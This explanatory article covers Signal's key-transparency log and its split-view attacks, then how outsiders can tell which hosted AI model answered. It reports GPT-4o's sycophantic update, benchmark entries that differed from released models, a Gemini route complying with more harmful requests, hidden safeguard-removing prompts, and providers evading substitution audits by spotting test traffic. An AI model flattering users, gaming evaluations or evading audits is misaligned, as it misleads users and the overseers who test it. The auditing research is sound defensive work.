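Mallory could try to avoid this by keeping two ledgers. She shows Bob the one with her key and Alice the one without it, and each phone's checks succeed. This is a *split view*, which the draft standards call a fork. To prevent this, each log auditor promises to sign only one version of any page, so Mallory can get valid signatures for Alice's ledger or Bob's, but not both.

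She could also keep one ledger and act quickly. She adds her key, waits until Bob has looked Alice up, and then adds another entry that restores Alice's real key before Alice's phone next checks. To catch this, Bob has to look Alice up again, and his phone will find that her key differs from the one it received before. He then has to ask her about it through another channel, as he would if her safety number changed.

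In a cruder attack, Mallory leaves the log alone and gives Bob's app a false key when it requests Alice's. The log is still accurate, so neither the auditors nor Alice's phone will find anything wrong. Bob's app would detect the mismatch if he tapped "Verify automatically" on the safety number screen. The self-check runs automatically, but Yen writes that users have to start the check of a contact themselves. If Bob never does, the log doesn't protect him against this attack.

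### Three signatures and a seven-day window

According to Trail of Bits, Signal's apps currently require signatures from three log auditors. Signal, Trail of Bits and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, each run one. Yen's announcement names only Cloudflare and Trail of Bits because it lists the third-party auditors.

The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* counts two auditors and suggests watching for a third. A third signature already exists, but it adds little protection if the attacker controls Signal, so the article is right that another outside auditor would strengthen the system.

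Because the apps require all three signatures, one honest auditor is enough to stop a split view. McMillion's draft would allow a group of auditors to sign by majority. Signal's stricter rule makes collusion harder, but it also lets any one auditor disable the whole check by going offline for long enough.

Signal's *key-transparency-auditor*, a program that other auditors can use as a model, fetches new entries every minute by default and recomputes the trees. Every hour, or after a million updates, it signs the current root, called the *tree head*, and sends back the signature. If it finds an inconsistency, it stops sending signatures. It has no way to contact users, so they find out only when their apps no longer have a recent signature.

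Trail of Bits wrote its own auditor from the specification, so that a mistake in Signal's program wouldn't automatically be in both. *signal-auditor* (2025), open-source software for the same role, has only about 1,500 lines of its own code, though it relies on far more code from libraries.

An app accepts a tree head if, within the past seven days, all three auditors have signed it or an earlier tree head that it extends. Suppose they all sign on Monday at noon, and an hour later Mallory splits the log into one branch for Alice and one for Bob, with her key only in Bob's. The auditors keep signing Alice's branch, so Bob's phone receives no new signatures. Monday's signatures remain valid for Bob's branch because they cover the part of the log that both branches share. They expire at noon the following Monday, and his app starts to show a warning. Trail of Bits therefore says that a fully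 malicious server could maintain a split view for at most a week before the warnings begin.

Mallory can't end the split undetected in the meantime. Bob's phone requires a consistency proof from the last version of the log it saw, and Alice's branch doesn't extend that version. Mallory has to keep Bob on the false branch permanently or let his checks fail. If Bob and Alice discover the split, they can publish their two conflicting tree heads, both signed by Signal's log, as proof of misconduct.

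However, Bob loses that evidence if he reinstalls the app during the week, because reinstalling erases his phone's record of which version it received. McMillion therefore recommends a permitted delay much shorter than the usual time between such losses. Seven days should be short enough for most people, unless Mallory can make Bob reinstall.

The draft describes two ways to find a split without auditors. Phones could compare tree heads directly, for instance through a QR code, or a phone could repeat its query anonymously, so that Mallory doesn't know which branch to show. Signal goes partway toward the second method, since its look-ups aren't tied to a user account.

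### From website certificates to WhatsApp

Signal adopted this technique late. *Auditing Key Transparency*, a 2025 talk by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, traces it to Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website certificates that Laurie and colleagues specify. Google launched the first of these logs in 2013. In 2015, a research design called CONIKS applied the idea to messaging users' keys. Later designs, SEEMless in 2019 and Parakeet in 2023, made the technique efficient enough for very large services. WhatsApp, Apple's iMessage and the email provider Proton launched logs in 2023.

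The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group the same year. An early proposal, IETF's *Key Transparency* (2023), already had the central log and the search for one person's entries. McMillion and Linker revised their protocol on 2 November 2026, and it is still a draft. Signal adapted an earlier version for its own app, so its system doesn't follow the current text exactly.

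WhatsApp's directory is the best-documented case of outside auditing. Meunier and Galicer explain how the auditing has worked since September 2024 in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. WhatsApp collects changes into batches called *epochs*. Each epoch's label contains a counter, the digest of the previous tree and the digest of the new one. Epoch 1001's label, for example, includes the digest of the tree that epoch 1000 ended with, so the labels form a chain.

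Cloudflare then checks that it has never signed a different epoch with that number, adds a timestamp and signs. This takes little computation and rules out a split view, as long as Cloudflare is honest. Later, Cloudflare downloads the changes and rebuilds the affected parts of the tree to confirm that WhatsApp only added to the directory. This takes much more computation, so Cloudflare lets it lag behind signing. Its public dashboard therefore shows the last signed epoch and the last verified epoch separately. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) announced the dashboard for WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger.

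Anyone can repeat the second job to check Cloudflare's calculations, because WhatsApp's proofs are public. Cloudflare's *Monitor the Auditor* describes a command-line tool for doing so. But a valid proof for epoch 1001 alone doesn't show that WhatsApp gave everyone the same epoch 1001, so users still depend on Cloudflare to sign only one version of it.

### What went wrong in practice

Galicer and colleagues reported that WhatsApp's log did not always run as designed. It is supposed to publish a new epoch every 30 seconds, but during some incidents it stopped, and Cloudflare had nothing new to sign until WhatsApp resolved the problem. Changes piled up in the meantime. The backlog made the proofs six times larger, which exceeded the capacity Cloudflare had planned for, and verification slowed down.

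Another difficulty was that Cloudflare includes the current time in what it signs, which makes it hard to replay a signature after a fault. The speakers reported no corruption of the log or the auditor up to that point, but they had prepared for it. The options included restoring a backup or restarting the log from scratch, and the plan involved a new release of WhatsApp.

These incidents make Signal's seven-day window easier to understand. If the app warned users after an hour without a signature, every stalled server would set off false alarms on millions of phones. A week gives three organisations time to repair their systems, but it also gives an attacker a week before the app warns users.

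An auditor that loses its records has to accept some version of the log as its new starting point, and an attacker could try to supply a false one. Trail of Bits has promised to announce on its blog if it resets its auditor or replaces its signing key. Outsiders could then ask why, although few Signal users are likely to read the announcement.

There are few auditors so far, which Galicer and colleagues attribute to a shortage of expertise, incompatible designs and the cost of auditing at WhatsApp's scale.

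### Is it as good as comparing safety numbers?

Yen writes that the checks together "provide the same assurance as manually verifying safety numbers". That is a fair description of what they test, since both methods check whether the key Bob has for Alice is the one her phone made. Neither method shows who is holding the phone.

Detecting interference can take longer with the log than with safety numbers. If Alice and Bob compare safety numbers in person, they learn at once whether Mallory is between them. With the log, Bob can get a green checkmark for a false key if Mallory has logged it properly and Alice's phone hasn't checked the log yet. Yen acknowledges that neither Alice nor Bob is guaranteed to catch the interference immediately, and promises only that they will detect it eventually. Mallory may have read many messages by then.

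The alarm is also easy to miss. Trail of Bits reports that when Alice's app finds a key it doesn't expect, it shows the message "Automatic Key Verification is currently unavailable for your device." She gets the same message if the app can't verify the log. The check can also be unavailable for harmless reasons, such as a wrong clock setting, according to Signal's help page. So the one warning that could reveal an attack looks like a service outage. Wu and colleagues found that people misread or ignored Signal's older notices, even though those at least indicated that something had changed. Alice would have to take this vaguer notice seriously, work out its cause and then warn Bob outside Signal. This seems to be the weakest part of the system, and also one of the easiest to improve, since a separate message for an unexpected key would help a lot.

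Bob also has to trust more people. A safety number depends on the two phones and the channel over which their owners compare it. The automatic check also depends on at least one of the three log auditors, all chosen by Signal, refusing to sign a split view. Signal's example auditing program needs a certificate to identify itself to Signal's server, so a sceptical researcher can't just connect and start auditing. WhatsApp's published proofs are better in this respect. Signal sensibly lets users who don't want to rely on third parties switch the feature off and compare safety numbers instead, but in doing so it concedes that the two methods don't give quite the same assurance.

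Cloudflare's position is also a concern because it now audits both WhatsApp and Signal. The Next Web points out that this concentrates a lot of responsibility in a company that already handles so much web traffic. The article considers Trail of Bits a good answer for Signal, and it is right about fraud, since Cloudflare can't help Mallory split Signal's log unless Trail of Bits signs too. Nobody pays Trail of Bits for this work, so it has no fee to lose by refusing. But a long failure at Cloudflare could interrupt the checks on both apps at once. Messages would stay encrypted, but users would have to go back to comparing numbers.

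However, few people compare safety numbers unprompted, as Wu and colleagues' study showed. Alice's self-check runs on her phone even if she has never heard of a key, and an attacker who logs a false key for her leaves a lasting record. So although the self-check is slower than comparing safety numbers, it is probably more useful to most people.

Automatic verification works only if Bob's phone has Alice's current phone number. It is unavailable if they met through a username or if she has since changed her number. Meunier and Galicer consider key substitution most threatening to journalists and activists, who often have good reasons to keep their phone numbers private. The people most at risk may therefore benefit least. A reporter who knows a source only by username still has to arrange a way to compare the 60 digits.

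## Does a model's name or version show which system answered?

When Bob looks up Alice's phone number in Signal's directory, he gets one key, which stays the same until she registers with a new one. The name of a hosted AI model is tied much less closely to a particular system, because the provider's computers use it only to decide where to send a request.

Providers use several kinds of name. "GPT-5" refers to a whole product family. An *alias*, such as gpt-4o, refers to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it. A *snapshot* name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, includes a date and is supposed to refer to one fixed version. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a similar range of names in Git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code. A branch name follows the newest code. A tag marks a particular release, but somebody can move it. A commit hash is a digest of the content,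 so it can't come to refer to anything else. An alias is like a branch name, and a snapshot name is like a tag because the provider can change which version it refers to. Hosted models have no public name that works like a commit hash.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, compared what nine developers publish about the models they serve. All nine offered versioned names, and five documented names that users can pin to one snapshot. Only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. None published anything that lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the safety documents. One rater scored the developers and a co-author then audited the evidence, but the scores cover only what outsiders can see.

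DeepSeek has offered the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has pointed it to several versions of the model in that time. This suits people who always want the newest version, but anyone reading a safety result for "deepseek-chat" needs to know the test date to tell which version was tested.

### OpenAI's fingerprint field

Ristea and Mavroudis define what a name would have to do for a safety result to stay attached to it. Let *i* be the name and *c* the circumstances of one request, such as its time, its place and the user's account. A *resolution*, *r*, is whatever leads from the name to a configuration, *s*. The name is a stable reference over a set of circumstances *C* if

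$$r(i; c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

A model's name can refer to the same system for one user over an afternoon without doing so for all users over a year. If a regulator certifies a model for everyone in Europe until next December, the name has to refer to the same system for all of those users until then.

Ristea and Mavroudis then tested the most detailed label that any provider supplied. OpenAI's API can return a short code called system_fingerprint with each answer. According to OpenAI's documentation, the code identifies the configuration behind the answer, and developers should treat a new code as a sign that something has changed. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt every time, from the same account and with the same settings.

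| Model name | Kind of name | Different codes | Share of the commonest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |

The last column limits how often two answers can have the same code. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers with code *k*, the chance that two answers picked at random match is

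$$\sum_k p_k^2 \;\le\; p_{\max} \sum_k p_k \;=\; p_{\max}$$

That is at most 7.2% for gpt-4.1 and at most 18.8% for the steadiest snapshot. An auditor who recorded the code during a test and checked again a month later would usually find a different one, whether or not anything important had changed.

A new code does not necessarily mean new weights. A supposedly frozen GPT-4.1 snapshot returned 163 codes in two months. Most of these far more likely reflect different servers, software releases or hardware than different versions of the model, although OpenAI has not published exactly what the field means. The codes do seem to contain some information about the model version. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI's documentation says it points to, while the May and November snapshots shared none with any other name.

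Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names was stable enough. This goes a little further than their data, because they define a name as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations, and a code can't show whether a difference is material. The data do show that the field containing these codes is no use as a reference. OpenAI writes the codes itself, so a dishonest provider could keep sending an old one. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

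Some variation in a model's output is normal even when nobody has changed the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible next words. The probabilities fluctuated around an average from request to request. One reason is that a server processes several users' requests together, which slightly affects the arithmetic for each one. Another is that successive requests often go to different chips.

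### The parts behind the name

An operator can change any part of the served system without changing its name, and a digest of the weight files would reveal only some of these changes.

| Part | A change that leaves the name alone | Does the digest of the weight files change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training to make the model friendlier | Yes |
| Numerical precision | Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 | Only if the digest covers the rounded copy |
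| System prompt | A new line that asks for shorter answers | No |
| Misuse filters | A lower threshold for blocking a request | No |
| Retrieved documents and tools | A rebuilt search index | No |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Less reasoning by default | No |
| Serving software and hardware | A new compiler or type of chip | No |
| Routing | Some requests go to a different server | No, the files themselves stay the same |

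Abraham and Bucknall group such changes into three layers. The *model layer* is the weights, the *system layer* includes prompts, filters, retrieval and routing, and the *surface layer* covers differences between products, such as a company's chatbot and its API. They point out that current rules focus on the model layer, although many of the changes happen in the other two.

Most of these changes are probably routine updates. Some are deliberate differences in what users get, some are mistakes, and a few may be deliberate substitutions of a cheaper model. A user who notices that the answers have become worse can't tell from the answers alone which of these happened.

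### Routine updates

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a version it had trained further. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about another day.

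So within a week, someone who chose GPT-4o could have been talking to the old model, the new model, or the new model with different instructions. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The company said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the launch a year earlier.

A check on the weights would have detected the retraining but not Sunday's new prompt. It also wouldn't have shown that the new model was worse. OpenAI knew which model it was releasing, and released it because the test results looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release.

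A year later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the spring of 2026, none of which involved the weights:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It explained this to users in the app.
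- On 26 March, it introduced a bug. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it was doing things.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that told the model to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

Claude Opus 4.6 kept its name through all three changes, which Anthropic had undone by 20 April. None of them affected the API, so an auditor who tested Opus 4.6 through the API that month would have found nothing wrong. That result would have been correct for API customers, but it wouldn't have described what people were getting in Claude Code.

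Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for changes every hour for more than four months, using a statistical test on next-word probabilities. They found nine likely changes on 14 endpoints at the host Fireworks, seven on 36 at Nebius and 11 on 71 at Chutes. The Fireworks rate is about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, so a system there would, on average, change before a one-year safety certificate expired. But the test detects new software or hardware as well as new weights, and some of the changes may not have mattered.

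### One name, different users

Two people can also get different systems under the same name on the same day. OpenAI tests new versions of its models on a small number of ChatGPT users before releasing them to everyone. A provider may apply different rules in different countries, or release an update gradually.

The differences are easiest to see with open-weight models, because many companies can host the same one. *Forty Questions* (2026) audited 104 endpoints of 14 open models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Some hosts declared 16-bit weights, others used 8 or 4 bits, and some didn't state the precision. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. Prices for one model differed by up to a factor of thirty. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that hosts also differ in speed and in context window,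 the amount of text the model can take in at once, so a long contract that fits at one host may be too long for another.

A careful customer could look up most of these differences. In June 2026, an independent researcher found a more worrying one. The researcher sent gemini-3.1-pro-preview the same 100 harmful requests at the same time through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, with the same system prompt and settings. Eleven AI models from different companies judged the answers. By their median rating, the model complied with 57% of the requests sent through OpenRouter and 12% of those sent directly to Google.

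The researcher repeated the test three days later and found a large gap in the same direction. As a control, the researcher also sent both copies of each request through OpenRouter. The model complied with about 19% of the requests in each set, so the test itself was not producing the gap. OpenRouter also offered two routes that it labelled as Google services, Vertex and AI Studio. By a narrower count of compliance, the model complied with 27 requests through Vertex and two through AI Studio, although both routes reported the same dated version.

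Nearly all the differences between OpenRouter and Google's own API were on moderately serious requests, such as those involving hacking, fraud and misinformation. On the 14 most serious requests, the model complied with two through OpenRouter and one through Google. An auditor who tested only for help with weapons of mass destruction could easily have concluded that the two services were equally safe.

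The dated version's results also changed over time. On the same narrower count, compliance through OpenRouter was 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and then 19% over twelve days. Each figure comes from a single run, and the model's output is partly random. Between the first two runs, 36 of the 100 decisions changed even though the total stayed the same, so the downward trend is more reliable than any one figure.

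The cause is unknown. The two routes may have had different hidden instructions, settings or weights, or OpenRouter may have changed the requests before passing them on. Switching off Google's documented safety filters made no difference. OpenRouter supplied the labels "Vertex" and "AI Studio", and the researcher couldn't confirm them. The experiment covers only one model name and one intermediary, so it can't show how common such gaps are. It does show that a name and a dated version don't always determine how a model will respond to a harmful request, which a safety audit is supposed to establish.

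### Faults in the serving machinery

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains three faults that made the company's Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much longer context window. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, the next ones would probably go there too.

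An outside test could easily have missed this in early August. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of going astray, the chance that a test of 100 requests would include no misrouted ones is

$$0.992^{100} \approx 0.45$$

Even if a test had included a misrouted request, the tester would have had to notice that the answer was slightly worse. Misrouting also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004%, or four in a million, on Google's Vertex AI. An auditor using Vertex AI would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

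The second fault was a misconfiguration on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so users who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The third was a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which next word was the most probable. Sometimes the best candidate was dropped altogether, and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

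Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read. On 9 September, five weeks after the first bug began, the company's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), listed for users the models and dates affected by two of the bugs.

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who sympathised with the difficulty of serving a model at this scale, which Anthropic does on three kinds of hardware. Anthropic's detailed explanation makes its account believable, but users still had to take its word for it, because a company that quietly lowered quality to save money at busy times would get much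 the same complaints.

Someone inside the company can also cause a fault. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on the social network X. The official explanations were rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third. The two attributed to employees resemble the insider attack Yen considers for Signal, except that the Grok insiders had to change only some text.

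Without a record of what was running, investigators may be unable to reconstruct an incident. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

### The model tested and the model released

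Sometimes evaluators test a different version of a model from the one released to the public. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots and vote for the better one. It came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who downloaded the public version noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the LMArena version.

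Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes LMArena as saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a customised model, optimised for human preference. LMArena then added the public version and changed its rules. The public version came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

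Meta had a partial defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid custom versions and that Meta had labelled the entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". So the full name distinguished the two models. But most people remember and repeat the short name, and Meta didn't mention that the result came from a different model than the one they could download. LMArena could settle the matter by testing the public version because Meta had published the weights. With a closed model, it would have had to ask the developer for access to the right one.

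OpenAI's o3, a closed model, is an example. In December 2024, before o3's release, the non-profit ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard. The model scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with far more. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it answered too few puzzles for a reliable score.

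OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the preview. It had further training for chat and other products, could also handle images, and used less computing power per question. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the public model directly on it. With so many differences, nobody can say how much of the drop in scores came from the weights and how much from the reduced computing power.

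ARC Prize handled this well. It now calls the earlier model "o3-preview", and it added a note to the top of its original announcement, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, saying that the released version is not the one it tested. But it relied on OpenAI for that information. The low scores alone would have strongly suggested that the model was different, though a change in settings could also have caused them.

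The test can also change. OpenAI said in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, a mathematics test. The research group Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model the following April. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, the set of problems had changed between the two results, so comparing the scores can't show how much of the difference came from changes to the model. The newsletter article *Version Drift* recommends that evaluators record the versions of the test, the scoring code and the model.

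### What a check has to cover

An auditor with a reliable digest of the weights each of these services used could have detected GPT-4o's retraining and distinguished the two Mavericks and the two versions of o3. But the digest would have stayed the same when someone altered Grok's prompt, when Claude Code began losing its own reasoning, and when a compiler bug discarded the most probable word. Nobody outside Google knows whether the digest would have differed between the two routes to Gemini.

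A check of the weights' digest would miss some changes that affect safety. A system prompt can tell the model what to refuse, and a filter can block a dangerous request before the model sees it. If an operator removes both, the weights and their digest stay the same as when the auditor approved the system. A check meant to support a safety claim therefore has to cover the prompt, filters, tools and settings as well as the weights. It also has to cover the product that people use, since Claude Code and the API can differ.

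Checking the system once a day isn't enough. In the worst hour of a routing error at Anthropic, about one Sonnet 4 request in six went to the wrong server. An inspector who checked a correctly configured server would have found nothing wrong. To find out which system produced a particular answer, the user needs evidence tied to that answer, such as a signed receipt.

Checking a digest of the entire configuration would cause the same trouble with false alarms as Signal's safety numbers, because the digest might change as often as OpenAI's fingerprint codes. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for deciding which changes should require disclosure or a new evaluation, based on the model's capabilities, shifts in its behaviour and which component the provider altered.

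Rules of this kind would help, but developers can't always tell in advance which changes matter. Anthropic tested its instruction about shorter answers for several weeks and saw no problem. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance with the instruction. A developer that had to report only important changes would probably have left this one out. It seems safer to record every change and send alerts only for those that meet agreed criteria. If people later notice that a model is behaving differently, an auditor can then search the record for the cause.

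## Can outsiders identify a model from its answers?

Any digest or signed receipt for a hosted model has to come from the provider. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers can't, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. But customers can collect a service's answers and compare them with those from a trusted copy of the model. For open-weight models, this catches many substitutions, but it misses subtle ones and sometimes leads to accusations against honest providers.

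### Comparing two sets of answers

Because a model's answers vary, the auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to the reference weights, with the same settings, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. This is called a *two-sample test*. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied it to hosted language models in *Model Equality Testing*.

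Suppose a prompt asks a yes-or-no question. The genuine model answers "yes" 80% of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 60% of the time. Gao and colleagues measure the gap with a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It needs a rule, *k*, that scores how alike two answers are. In this example, *k* is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. With *P* for the reference model's answers and *Q* for the service's, the formula is

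$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k]$$

The three terms are the average similarity between two reference answers, between two answers from the service, and between one answer from each. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two answers from the substitute with probability 0.52, and one answer from each with probability 0.56. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if the service ran the genuine model.

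Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues compare two answers character by character and count the positions that match. "The cat sat" and "The cat ran" match in 9 of 11 positions.

Even two batches of answers from the same model will differ a little. To find out how large a gap chance can produce, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them into two groups at random and computes the MMD again, repeating this many times. If only three of 1,000 random splits give a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

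### False alarms and missed substitutions

Say the auditor asks the yes-or-no question 100 times and flags the service if the number of "yes" answers differs from 80 by nine or more.

| What the service does | Chance of "yes" | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the genuine model for every request | 80% | 3% |
| Runs the substitute for every request | 60% | 99% |
| Runs the substitute for one request in five | 76% | 15% |

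The rule nearly always catches a complete substitution, but it misses 85% of the providers who substitute a fifth of the answers. Mixing makes substitution much harder to detect because the MMD is a squared distance. When the substitute gives a fifth of the answers, the MMD falls to a twenty-fifth of its value under complete substitution, from 0.08 to 0.0032.

Asking more questions makes the provider who mixes easier to catch. With 1,000 requests and a margin of 28, the chance of detection rises from 15% to about 82%, while the false-alarm rate stays at about 3%.

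Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false accusations if cheating is rare. If 20 of 1,000 services use the substitute for every request, the 100-question test will flag nearly all of them, along with about 32 of the 980 honest ones, so most of the flagged services will be honest.

### Eleven of 31 Llama services

Gao and colleagues first tried their test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages, and collected about ten answers per prompt. The test's median *power* (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% across a range of alterations, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits and adding a watermark to the text. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

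It also detected further training more than half the time, even after a single pass over 1,000 examples. This worked even when the new training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so training on one subject evidently changes how a model writes about others.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say they didn't share the results with any of the companies before publication.

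Perplexity failed every test. The answers from its version of one Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The test can't determine why answers differ from the reference. Perplexity may have run a different model, or it may have changed a sampling setting, which could also explain why its answers to the same prompt were unusually similar to each other.

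### Can a provider hide from the test?

A provider that recognises test traffic can treat it differently. Traffic from Gao and colleagues' method is fairly easy to recognise because the method repeats each prompt about ten times.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026) describes a test that sends each prompt to the service only once and runs it 100 times on the reference weights. The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so they resemble ordinary use.

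The auditor then scores each answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next words its words tend to be. Unexpected words give a high score. The answer's *rank* is the share of the reference model's answers that score lower:

$$r = \frac{\text{number of reference answers with a lower score}}{100}$$

If 37 of the 100 reference answers score lower than the service's answer, its rank is 0.37 (the test breaks ties at random). When the service runs the genuine model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the reference answers, so every rank is equally likely. Over 100 prompts, about ten answers should then rank above 0.9. If 30 do, the service is probably running something else. Like the MMD test, this test compares distributions. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes this approach from rerunning an answer with the same random seed.

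Zhu and colleagues simulated providers who used a substitute model for anywhere from 0% to 100% of their answers. They averaged each test's statistical power over that whole range, giving both tests the same number of requests to the service.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma rounded to 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma rounded to 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama rounded to 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
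| Llama rounded to 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral rounded to 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral rounded to 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Hidden prompt that removes safeguards | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

The tests had a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a test with a power of 0.049 does no better than accusing providers at random. Both tests were good at detecting a hidden prompt that told the model to ignore its safeguards, which is probably the more dangerous change.

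Cai and colleagues are more pessimistic. They tried the MMD test with 25 Wikipedia prompts, as Gao and colleagues had. With smaller models whose weights had been rounded, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, even when the substitute answered every request. The test did better with larger models, but its power fell to about 5% when an 8-bit copy gave a fifth of the answers and the original gave the rest.

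Other methods were no better at detecting rounding. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell the original models from their rounded copies, and the classifiers were right about half the time. In earlier work, similar classifiers had distinguished entirely different models with about 98% accuracy. Ordinary exams were little help either. On a test of general knowledge, a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

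The strongest software method Cai and colleagues found compares the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which are very sensitive to the weights. But many providers don't reveal these probabilities, and any provider can stop revealing them. The researchers conclude that users have no robust software method that works everywhere against a determined provider.

Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, call their test robust to providers who reroute or mix answers when they detect a test. They assume that the provider can't tell test prompts from ordinary ones, and that the auditor knows the settings and has the genuine weights, whereas Cai and colleagues assume that a provider can recognise known test questions, hide its settings and withhold word probabilities. Cai and colleagues also didn't try the rank test, which other researchers were developing at the same time.

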